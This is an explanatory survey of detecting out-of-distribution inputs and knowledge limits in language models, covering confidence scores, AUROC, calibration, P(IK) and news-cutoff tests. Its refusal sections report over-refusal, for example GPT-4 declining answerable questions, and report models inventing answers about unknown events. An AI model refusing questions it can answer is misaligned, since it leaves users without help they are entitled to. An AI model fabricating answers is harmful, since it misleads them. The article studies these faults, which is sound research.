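# Out-of-distribution detection in language models, tested with questions at the edge of their knowledge

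## When a question lies outside what a model knows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ from the data a model learned from, as a warning not to trust its answers to them. The "distribution" is the pattern of which kinds of input occur in those data and how often, and inputs that fit the pattern are in-distribution. Researchers first studied the problem in small systems that sort images or texts into categories, and later in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because people ask language models about any subject, the problem there usually narrows to whether a model can detect that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

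### A classifier always picks a label

Take an image classifier that has seen only cats and dogs, and show it an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this example. The classifier will return "cat" or "dog", because it has no other output. For each class the network computes a raw number z, and a formula called the softmax turns the raw numbers into probabilities:

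p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog))

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs gives the two animals probabilities that add up to 1, even when the picture shows an airplane. The probabilities need not be equal. They are calculated from the exponentials of two raw scores, so a lead of 3 for one score gives that animal a probability of 95%. The airplane can produce such a lead if it happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes the same behaviour in ReLU networks, a very common type.

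Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless built a usable detector from these numbers. The 91% is misleading on its own, but a randomly chosen digit that the classifier got right outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Their baseline uses the highest class probability as a confidence score (any number used to predict whether the model can handle an input) and flags any input that scores below a threshold. Many later methods change only the score.

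Li and colleagues think the score measures the wrong quantity. A classifier can be unsure which label fits an input without the input being foreign to it. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several labelled objects at once, so models trained on ImageNet are rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. Scores of this kind could barely separate those photographs from truly foreign ones. Models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as they were about familiar photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had treated predicting errors and detecting foreign inputs as separate problems, but the literature on language models often conflates them.

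### What changes with a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Like the cat-dog classifier, it always produces something, but unlike the classifier it can produce "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the term broadly, as any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. In tests of knowledge, it means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and "refusal" usually means the same. Abstention can also be partial, as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess, so graders have to decide how to classify such replies.

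The idea of "outside" is harder to carry over to language models. For a digit classifier, one can list the ten classes and inspect every training image. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, give two reasons why this fails for language models. The training text is either inaccessible or too large to search, and the models have no single task whose inputs could define the boundary, since the same model translates, writes code and answers history questions. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) still describes the boundary as blurry for models that learn from web-scale text.

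One way to be sure that an input is new to a model is to build a model for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes. A typo is therefore new to that model beyond reasonable doubt. However, the result covers only a toy model and typos, which any commercial model has seen millions of times in training.

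### Four substitutes for "outside the distribution"

With real models, researchers choose questions that they have independent reason to think the model doesn't know the answer to. They have used four kinds of question, and each lets in some that the model can answer, for a different reason.

The oldest case is a question outside a specialist model's field. Developers often fine-tune a general model by training it further on a narrow set of texts. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that this practice requires rethinking what "in-distribution" means, and they use the fine-tuning data as the reference. They give the example of MetaMath-7B, which was fine-tuned for mathematics problems. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it stated that 30 of the 50 states have them, worked out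 that 30/50 is 60%, took 60% of 50, and concluded that the country has 30 plants. This is plainly out-of-distribution behaviour, but it is not ignorance, because the model's first sentence had already answered the question. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of distant topics and much weaker detection of neighbouring ones.

Events after a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, make a cleaner test of knowledge. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, defines facts from before the cutoff as in-distribution and later ones as out-of-distribution. Researchers can use this test without seeing the training data, as long as they know the cutoff date. However, the two models could infer the answers to some questions about later news. Song and colleagues also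 point out that the test stops working once developers train a new model on the events.

A question that nobody can answer can be used regardless of a model's training cutoff. It may leave out a necessary number, rest on a false assumption, or concern something the tester invented. It stays unanswerable for later models, but a model might detect the flaw in the question without being able to detect the limits of its own knowledge. Some evidence suggests that these are different skills. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of abstention tests, finds that more accurate models abstain better on mathematics problems with missing information, and worse on questions about events after the cutoff.

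The last substitute is a real fact that the model being tested never learned. It comes closest to what people mean by not knowing, but it takes the most work, because the tester must first find out which facts each model doesn't know. Such facts are common. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), between 67% and 93% of a bank of factual questions in Arabic and English were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

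Calling a fact "unknown" to a model requires a definition of the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer correctly from memory and those it cannot. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) puts a fact inside the boundary if the model gets it right under at least one wording, and outside otherwise. To rule out lucky guesses, the model must give the correct answer a probability above a fixed level, which must exceed one half. No tester can try every wording, so *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes what a model's parameters hold from what a limited set of prompts can bring out. In practice, "outside the boundary" means that every wording tried has failed. The survey also separates facts unknown to one model from matters unknown to people in general, which is the difference between the last two substitutes.

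### Unfamiliar and unknown

Classifier research could treat strangeness as a fair sign of trouble, since an image from a class the model never saw has no correct label to find. With language models, the strangeness of a question and the model's ability to answer it come apart. The four cases look like this:

| | The model can answer | The model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic and wording | What is the capital of France? | What was a famous athlete's result in some minor early race? |
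| Unfamiliar topic or wording | The capital of France, asked in mock-Shakespearean English | When did a village that the training text barely mentions get its first school? |

The top right cell causes the most trouble because the question looks ordinary. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives an example from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal activations (the numbers the network computes while reading a question) separated athletes the model had encountered often in training from those it had not. Yet when asked about 42 of the familiar athletes, this model gave no answers that met a strict standard of correctness, and the version with 11 billion parameters gave only 19. A detector based on familiarity would have accepted all 42 questions for both models.

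*DecodingTrust* provides an example for the bottom left cell. It rewrites film reviews in unusual styles and asks models whether each is positive or negative. GPT-4 classified 94% of the original reviews correctly and 83% of those rewritten in the style of the Bible. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further, from 89% to 63%, where guessing would give about 50%. Some of that loss may come from the rewriting, since the version used for these figures allowed larger departures from the original text. A detector that rejected every biblical-style review would have discarded mostly correct answers from GPT-4.

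Researchers commonly measure how unfamiliar a text is by its perplexity. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced ten equally likely choices at every token. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use perplexity to estimate how far a text is from training data they cannot see. They checked this measure on OLMo, a model family whose training text is public, and found that it tracked how often a sentence's word sequences occur there. They then took true and false statements and added typos, translated them, or inverted the word order like the film character Yoda. As perplexity rose, their classifiers became worse at telling true from false using the model's activations,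 even on questions the model answered correctly in their ordinary form. Odd wording can therefore make a fact harder for the model to retrieve, but perplexity is still evidence of how familiar the wording is, and whether to trust an answer depends on whether the model knows the fact.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives three known questions confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown questions scores of 0.6 and 0.2. No threshold sorts all five correctly. The usual summary measure, the AUROC, doesn't require a choice of threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one known and one unknown question in which the known question scores higher. Here that is true of five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.83.

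The full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from a second way of calculating the same number. This method lowers the threshold step by step from the top and, at each step, plots the share of known questions that pass (the true-positive rate) against the share of unknown questions that pass (the false-positive rate). In the example, the curve is at a height of two thirds over the left half of the plot and at 1 over the right half, so the area beneath it is again 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that unknown questions tend to score higher than known ones.

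A system in use needs a threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) describes one strict choice. Under the standard definition, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) spells out, it is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. With only three known questions, all three have to pass. The threshold therefore drops to 0.4, the unknown question at 0.6 also passes, and the rate is 50%, which sounds much worse than 0.83. The gap also appears in larger tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with detectors that use the output probabilities or the raw numbers behind them, and the average FPR@95 was over 60%.

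Some papers, including *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), count OOD inputs as the positives instead. The detector must then catch 95% of the unknown inputs, and the false positives are known inputs that it flags by mistake. For the same five scores, the false positive rate is then one in three instead of one in two. AUROC is the same under either convention.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of unknown questions. This helps when comparing models that know very different shares of a test, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is when unknown questions are rare. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are unknown. A detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the known questions raises 108 warnings, 99 of which are false.

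None of these numbers measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every confidence that a well-calibrated model gives doesn't change the order of its answers, so the AUROC stays the same, but the answers now marked 40% are correct about 80% of the time. A model that gets 60% of questions right and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

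### Why a high refusal rate proves little

Many tests of language models measure only whether the model refused. Suppose two models both know the answers to the same 50 of 100 questions, and whenever either model answers, it gets the known questions right and the unknown ones wrong.

| | Refuses, of 50 known | Refuses, of 50 unknown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
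| Model B | 40 | 48 | 10 | 2 |

A distinguishes unknown questions from known ones better than B does. A's refusal rate is 60 percentage points higher on unknown questions than on known ones, while B's is 16 points higher. Treating refusal as a two-valued score and counting ties as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.80 for A and 0.58 for B. B refuses 88 of the 100 questions, and a model that refused that many at random would refuse about 44 of each kind, which is not far from B's 40 known and 48 unknown. B would still score higher on a test made up only of unknown questions, because it refuses 96% of them and A refuses 80%. B also gives fewer wrong answers, and a slightly higher share of the answers it attempts are right, at 83% against 80%.

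A model can refuse questions it could answer correctly, or answer questions it should refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, call the first fault over-refusal and the second overconfidence. They point out that telling a model to be cautious can raise its refusal rate without making it better at picking out the right questions to refuse. Refusals can also be raised without any such instruction. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) adjusted the activations at a single layer of Gemma-4-12B and raised its refusal rate on well-known Polish people and things from 24% to 100%. Adjusting the activations in the opposite direction lowered its refusal rate on unknown ones from 73% to zero.

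Comparing A and B requires the first column of the table, which a tester who sees only refusals cannot fill in. Pan and colleagues therefore run the test twice, the second time without the option to refuse, to see which of the refused questions the model gets right. From the two runs they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A value of 1 would mean that the model is always more likely to refuse the harder of two questions. The index also corrects the 0.58 for B's caution, which partly determines that figure along with how badly B discriminates. The correction assumes that refusals and errors follow a bell-curve model, so it is an estimate. On that assumption, A scores about 0.80 and B about 0.50. Five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia,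 close to B's score.

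## 2017 to 2022: detecting unfamiliar topics, then asking the model whether it knows

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their baseline at a machine-learning conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as still hard to beat. The method uses the highest class probability, which every classifier already computes, and needs no examples of out-of-distribution inputs.

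Its weakness comes from the softmax, which depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. In the cat-dog classifier, scores of −5 and −8 give the same 95% as scores of 12 and 9, even if the lower pair means the picture looks like neither animal. The exponential also magnifies small gaps, so doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the probability from 95% to 99.8%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* points out that the raw scores in ReLU networks are piecewise linear in the input. As an input moves further from the training data in one direction, the gap usually ends up growing linearly, and the probability approaches 100%.

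### Unfamiliar text

For text, the practical problem was often narrow. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dialogue system that handles a fixed list of requests and must detect when a user asks for something else.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the baseline worked well on some text and badly on other text. With a film-review classifier, it separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. With a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects, the AUROC was only 0.75 against five subjects the classifier had not seen. The baseline did worst with a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, where it barely separated words in blog posts from words in the newspaper (0.61). The tagger's average top probability on the blog words was 93%.

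In one of their speech experiments, they added background noise to recordings, and the recogniser's error rate barely rose, from 29.7% to 30.4%. Its confidence was therefore a weak signal of the noise. Adding a module trained to spot distortion raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97. The confidence score mostly tracks whether the classifier is likely to be wrong, so it tends to miss unusual inputs that don't cause errors. That is a flaw in a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but a user may want a score that ignores harmless differences.

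In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues ran the baseline on classifiers of short film reviews and fed them text from five other sources. Older models, including simple averages of word vectors, often detected the foreign text no better than chance. To catch 95% of newsgroup posts, they had to flag nearly every film review too. A similar classifier had scored 0.95 on product reviews in 2017, so a good result on one pair of datasets did not reliably predict a good result on another. Models such as BERT, which learn from a large body of general text before any specific task, always beat chance, though their confidence on familiar and foreign text still overlapped. The amount of text cannot fully explain the difference, because BERT had learned from about 3 billion tokens and one of the weaker word-vector methods from about 840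 billion.

### Answering what it can

A system that rejects all unfamiliar questions also rejects the ones it would have answered correctly. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) therefore judged their system, which could answer or abstain on each question, by how many questions it could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

The model was a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It answered by marking a stretch of the passage, so the experiment tested reading rather than memory. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia or questions about news articles. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, and between 40% and 50% of the questions from most of the other collections.

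On this mixture of questions, the probability the model gave its top answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. At a probability of 0.6, answers were right about 80% of the time for SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time for questions from outside SQuAD, so no single threshold suits both groups.

Kamath and colleagues added a second, much smaller model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was correct. The calibrator used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another collection, then tested it with a third.

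| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD examples only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and foreign examples | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice of questions | 74.9% | 66.6% |

About 70% of the gain at 80% accuracy came from having a calibrator at all, and the rest from showing it foreign examples. Some of the gain may also be particular to these datasets. Passage length differs a lot between the collections, so it partly reveals which one a question came from, and removing it lowered the figure from 56.1% to 51.7%. Questions typed into a chatbot come without this clue. But the grading was strict. In one pairing of collections, 62% of the confident "errors" that Kamath and colleagues inspected were valid alternative answers or slightly different stretches of the right text.

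Kamath and colleagues also tried the confidence scores on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. The calibrator scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for a trivial baseline. The added questions look just like the ordinary ones, and the original model got all of them wrong. They concluded that spotting unanswerable questions is a very different task from knowing when to abstain on unfamiliar ones.

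### Measuring distance from the training data

A model that writes summaries or translations doesn't produce a single class probability, so the natural replacement is the perplexity of its own output, which is low when the model assigns its words high probability. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, showed that this measure can be badly misleading. They trained a summariser on BBC news and gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On average, its summaries of these articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can have very low perplexity even though it is unrelated to the article.

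Their alternative ignores the probabilities and looks at embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents a text. They averaged the final-layer vectors over all the tokens of an input to get one vector z, and did the same for the output. From 10,000 training examples they computed the average embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the embeddings spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

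MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Dividing by the spread means that a deviation counts for less in directions where the training texts themselves vary a lot.

This distance has trouble with texts close to the training data, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) had proposed a correction for classifiers. Ren and colleagues adapted it. They computed a second distance, to a broad sample of web text, and subtracted it:

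relative distance = MD to the training data − MD to general text

An article at distance 40 from BBC news and 60 from the web sample scores 40 − 60 = −20 and counts as familiar. One at distances 60 and 45 scores +15 and counts as foreign. Subtracting the web distance discounts whatever would make a text unusual compared with any collection.

These are the AUROCs for telling other material from BBC news, based on the summaries that the model wrote:

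| Source of the text | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| News from 38 publications | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Forum discussions | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The correction helped more when Ren and colleagues used the article's embedding instead of the summary's. It raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.65 to 0.83.

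In English-to-French translation, perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. The relative distance of the input scored about 0.80 or more on eight of them, but only 0.39 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well, so failing to flag them did no harm. It was arguably a mistake to label them "out-of-distribution" just because they came from a different collection.

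Distance predicted quality poorly within familiar material. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5, then measured each score's rank correlation with the ratings. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.26 for perplexity and only 0.05 for the relative distance of the summary. On casual dialogues, the correlation for perplexity fell to 0.07. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave a correlation of 0.42 across all the rated material, against 0.30 for perplexity alone. A low-quality summary could come from a hard article of a familiar kind or from an unfamiliar kind of article, and each score detected one of these cases better than the other.

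The method compares a sample of the model's training data with a broader sample of text. Both were easy to find for a model trained for a narrow task. For a general-purpose model trained on the web, the two samples are nearly the same, and researchers spent the following years testing which of the existing detection methods still worked. By the time Ren and colleagues published in September 2022, others had started asking the model itself whether it knew the answer.

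### Confidence in an answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated when they answered questions. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

A language model assigns probabilities to wordings, so if it is confident of a fact but could phrase it in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, avoided this problem by training GPT-3 to state a confidence after each answer, such as "61%". They trained it on addition and subtraction questions, using its success rate on each type of problem as the target confidence. They tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average, while the probability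 it assigned to its answer was off by 34. On multiplication and division, however, its stated confidence was off by 19 points, whereas giving the same confidence for every question would have been off by only 8.5.

In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the most extensive study of the question up to then. They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all the experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict text.

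The researchers first tested multiple-choice questions in which the model only had to pick a lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size. But this task only requires comparing the options. A model could rate George Washington as a more likely first president than Michael Jackson without being capable of identifying when both names were wrong. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

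So they asked about one answer at a time. Suppose a model is asked for the third president of the United States and answers James Monroe. In a second prompt, they would show the model the question and this answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is P(True).

With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated, and often stayed near 50%. Adding twenty examples mostly fixed the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, especially where answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. A model's own answers are harder for it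 to judge because it tends to produce answers to which it already assigns a high probability.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to infer whether a model knows an answer from how much its responses vary when it is asked the same question many times. This worked to some extent for trivia. For programming problems, the method got worse as models grew, because larger models could write many different correct programs.

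### Predicting success before answering

P(True) is a judgement about the world, namely whether a given statement is correct. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a judgement about the model, so they defined P(IK), for "I know", as the model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly.

To train each model to predict whether it knows an answer, the researchers first had it answer every question in a large trivia collection 30 times, with some randomness. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then attached an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them that this definition can count random guessing as knowledge. If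 a model is asked to name a composite number up to 100 and picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four, so it appears to "know" the answer with a probability of 0.75.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. A harder test trained it only on trivia and then applied it to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the model knows the answer, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The last two columns come from a version trained on the first four tasks in the table but not on the word problems.

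| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Arithmetic is the clearest case of good ranking with poor calibration. The predictor trained on trivia put the problems in nearly the right order of difficulty, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.19. Training it on arithmetic lowered the score to 0.04. The ranking result may slightly overstate the predictor's ability, because the problems used numbers of one to five digits and much of their difficulty was visible from the length of the numbers.

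On the other unfamiliar tasks, the ranking was better than chance but weak. For the stories, the predictor gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant 50% guess. The Brier scores for word problems are less informative because the model failed most of those problems, so a low guess was usually close to the outcome.

When P(IK) was wrong on a new task, it was usually too low, which is the safer error for a system that abstains. After training on four tasks, the predictor was better calibrated on word problems, but its remaining error changed from underconfidence to overconfidence.

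For predictors trained only on trivia, the AUROC on arithmetic, stories and code also generally rose with model size. This gave some reason to hope that the transfer problem would shrink as models grew.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A predictor could do well on all these tests without any information about the model, just by recognising questions that tend to be hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this possibility with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, trained on different text. They looked at the trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

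| | Only model A was right | Only model B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.87 against 0.85), while the two were equally good at predicting A's. Most of what P(IK) had learned was therefore probably the general difficulty of questions, with a small part specific to the model. Later evidence weakens the case for that small part. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) finds that two models of about 70 billion parameters were no better at predicting their own correctness than each other's.

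Other results were better evidence that P(IK) responded to more than a question's topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles. On word problems, correct hints raised P(IK), wrong hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. Recognising familiar topics would not obviously explain these changes.

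### What researchers believed by late 2022

The 2022 results made it reasonable to believe that a language model has a usable signal of whether it can answer a question, and that this signal gets stronger as models get larger. They gave much less reason to trust the signal on new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues described the transfer of P(IK) as partial. Their open-ended tasks also used questions that had correct answers, so a low P(IK) showed only that a question was too hard for the model. The tasks did not test whether P(IK) would also be low for questions about events after the training data ended or about things that do not exist.

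They also had doubts about chatbots, which go through post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to people. A version of their model that had learned from human ratings looked badly calibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before the softmax flattened the probabilities and largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions, but they warned that heavier training might do damage that this kind of adjustment couldn't undo. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists post-training as a cause of poor calibration.

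Poor transfer also remained a problem. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from a trivia question whether the model would answer it correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

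## 2023: the training cutoff and unanswerable questions as tests

In 2023, researchers tested chatbots with questions about events after the training cutoff and questions that have no answer, neither of which Kadavath and colleagues had included in their open-ended tasks. OpenAI did not publish the internals of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so researchers had to rely on the chatbots' replies, and they mainly measured how often a chatbot declined to answer.

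### Old news and new news

*DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. GPT-4 generally lacked information about events after September 2021, so the paper treated 855 news questions from 2020 as in-distribution and 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD. Both sets came from *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022), which collected about 30 questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week.

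Each question has four options. The test has a second version with a fifth option, "I don't know", and choosing it counts as a refusal. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the chatbot gets right, and the refusal rate is the share that it declines. From these two follows its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer:

accuracy on answered questions = accuracy / (1 − refusal rate)

The table gives all three as percentages. The "wrong" column is what remains after right answers and refusals.

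| Model | News from | "I don't know" option | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2020 | no | 73.5 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | no | 44.5 | 19.8 | 35.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2020 | no | 77.4 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | no | 20.2 | 7.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2020 | yes | 69.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | yes | 32.3 | 17.1 | 50.6 | 65.4 |
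| GPT-4 | 2020 | yes | 60.8 | 2.5 | 36.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | yes | 9.5 | 1.5 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

Without the extra option, GPT-4 refused 15% of the old questions and 73% of the new ones. GPT-3.5's refusals rose much less, from 16% to 36%, and its wrong answers nearly doubled. GPT-4 answered 7% to 8% of the questions in each set wrongly, which is a good result for questions about events after its cutoff. Its accuracy on the questions it answered still fell from 91% to 74%, because it answered far fewer of the new questions while the share of all questions it got wrong barely changed. *DecodingTrust* takes this fall as evidence that both models make up answers about events they don't know.

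The extra option made GPT-4 refuse more often on both old and new questions. On the 2020 questions, its refusals rose by 22 percentage points, its wrong answers fell by about 5 points and its right answers fell by nearly 17. If its other answers stayed the same, about three in four of the added refusals were on questions it would otherwise have got right. The difference in refusal rates between new and old questions shrank slightly, from 58 points to 52. As a binary score for telling the two years apart, refusal therefore had an AUROC of 0.79 without the option and 0.76 with it.

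For GPT-3.5, the two ways of scoring give conflicting results. The option widened the difference between the years from 20 points to 37, so the model's refusals tracked the date better. But its accuracy on answered questions fell in both years, and *DecodingTrust* concludes that the option did not help the model identify what it was unsure of. That conclusion seems right insofar as refusals are meant to prevent errors, because refusals can track the date without doing so.

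Refusal rates also changed with details of the prompt unrelated to knowledge. When the prompt included five news questions from January 2021 with their answers, GPT-4's refusal rate on the 2020 questions fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. Without those examples, it had evidently refused many questions it could answer. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell to 1.3%, but it got no more questions right.

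### Working out the news

GPT-3.5 answered 44.5% of the 2023 questions correctly, although it should not have known about the events they covered. Some of these questions need no recent knowledge. Kasai and colleagues put the share at about 12% of their collection, and give the example of a question that mentions Internet Explorer's retirement and then asks what year the browser first appeared. *DecodingTrust* lists four 2023 questions that GPT-4 got right, none of which requires knowledge of 2023. One asked for the year of Beyoncé's first Grammy, and another asked which holiday millions of people in India were celebrating in early March.

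A model can answer other questions by elimination. One from January 2023 asks which former pope was buried that week, and the options are John Paul II, Paul VI, Pius XII and Benedict XVI. The first three had died by 2005, so a model can pick Benedict without knowing that he had died.

Guessing explains only part of GPT-3.5's score. Suppose it answered some questions from knowledge or inference and guessed the rest, with a one in four chance each time. To get 69% of its attempts right, it must have used knowledge or inference on about 59% of them, or 38% of all the 2023 questions. That is about three times the share of questions that need no recent knowledge, so it probably relied heavily on ruling out implausible options. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Its accuracy on news it had not seen stayed above the 25% expected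 from guessing, and they suggest common sense as the likely reason.

Kasai and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, without access to any documents, on 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023, using both multiple-choice and written-answer formats. It chose the right option 44.9% of the time, but its written answers matched the official ones only 15.3% of the time. Some of that difference comes from the strict grading, which required an exact match. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered the multiple-choice score to 34.1%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) repeats the cutoff test on newer models with open-ended questions.

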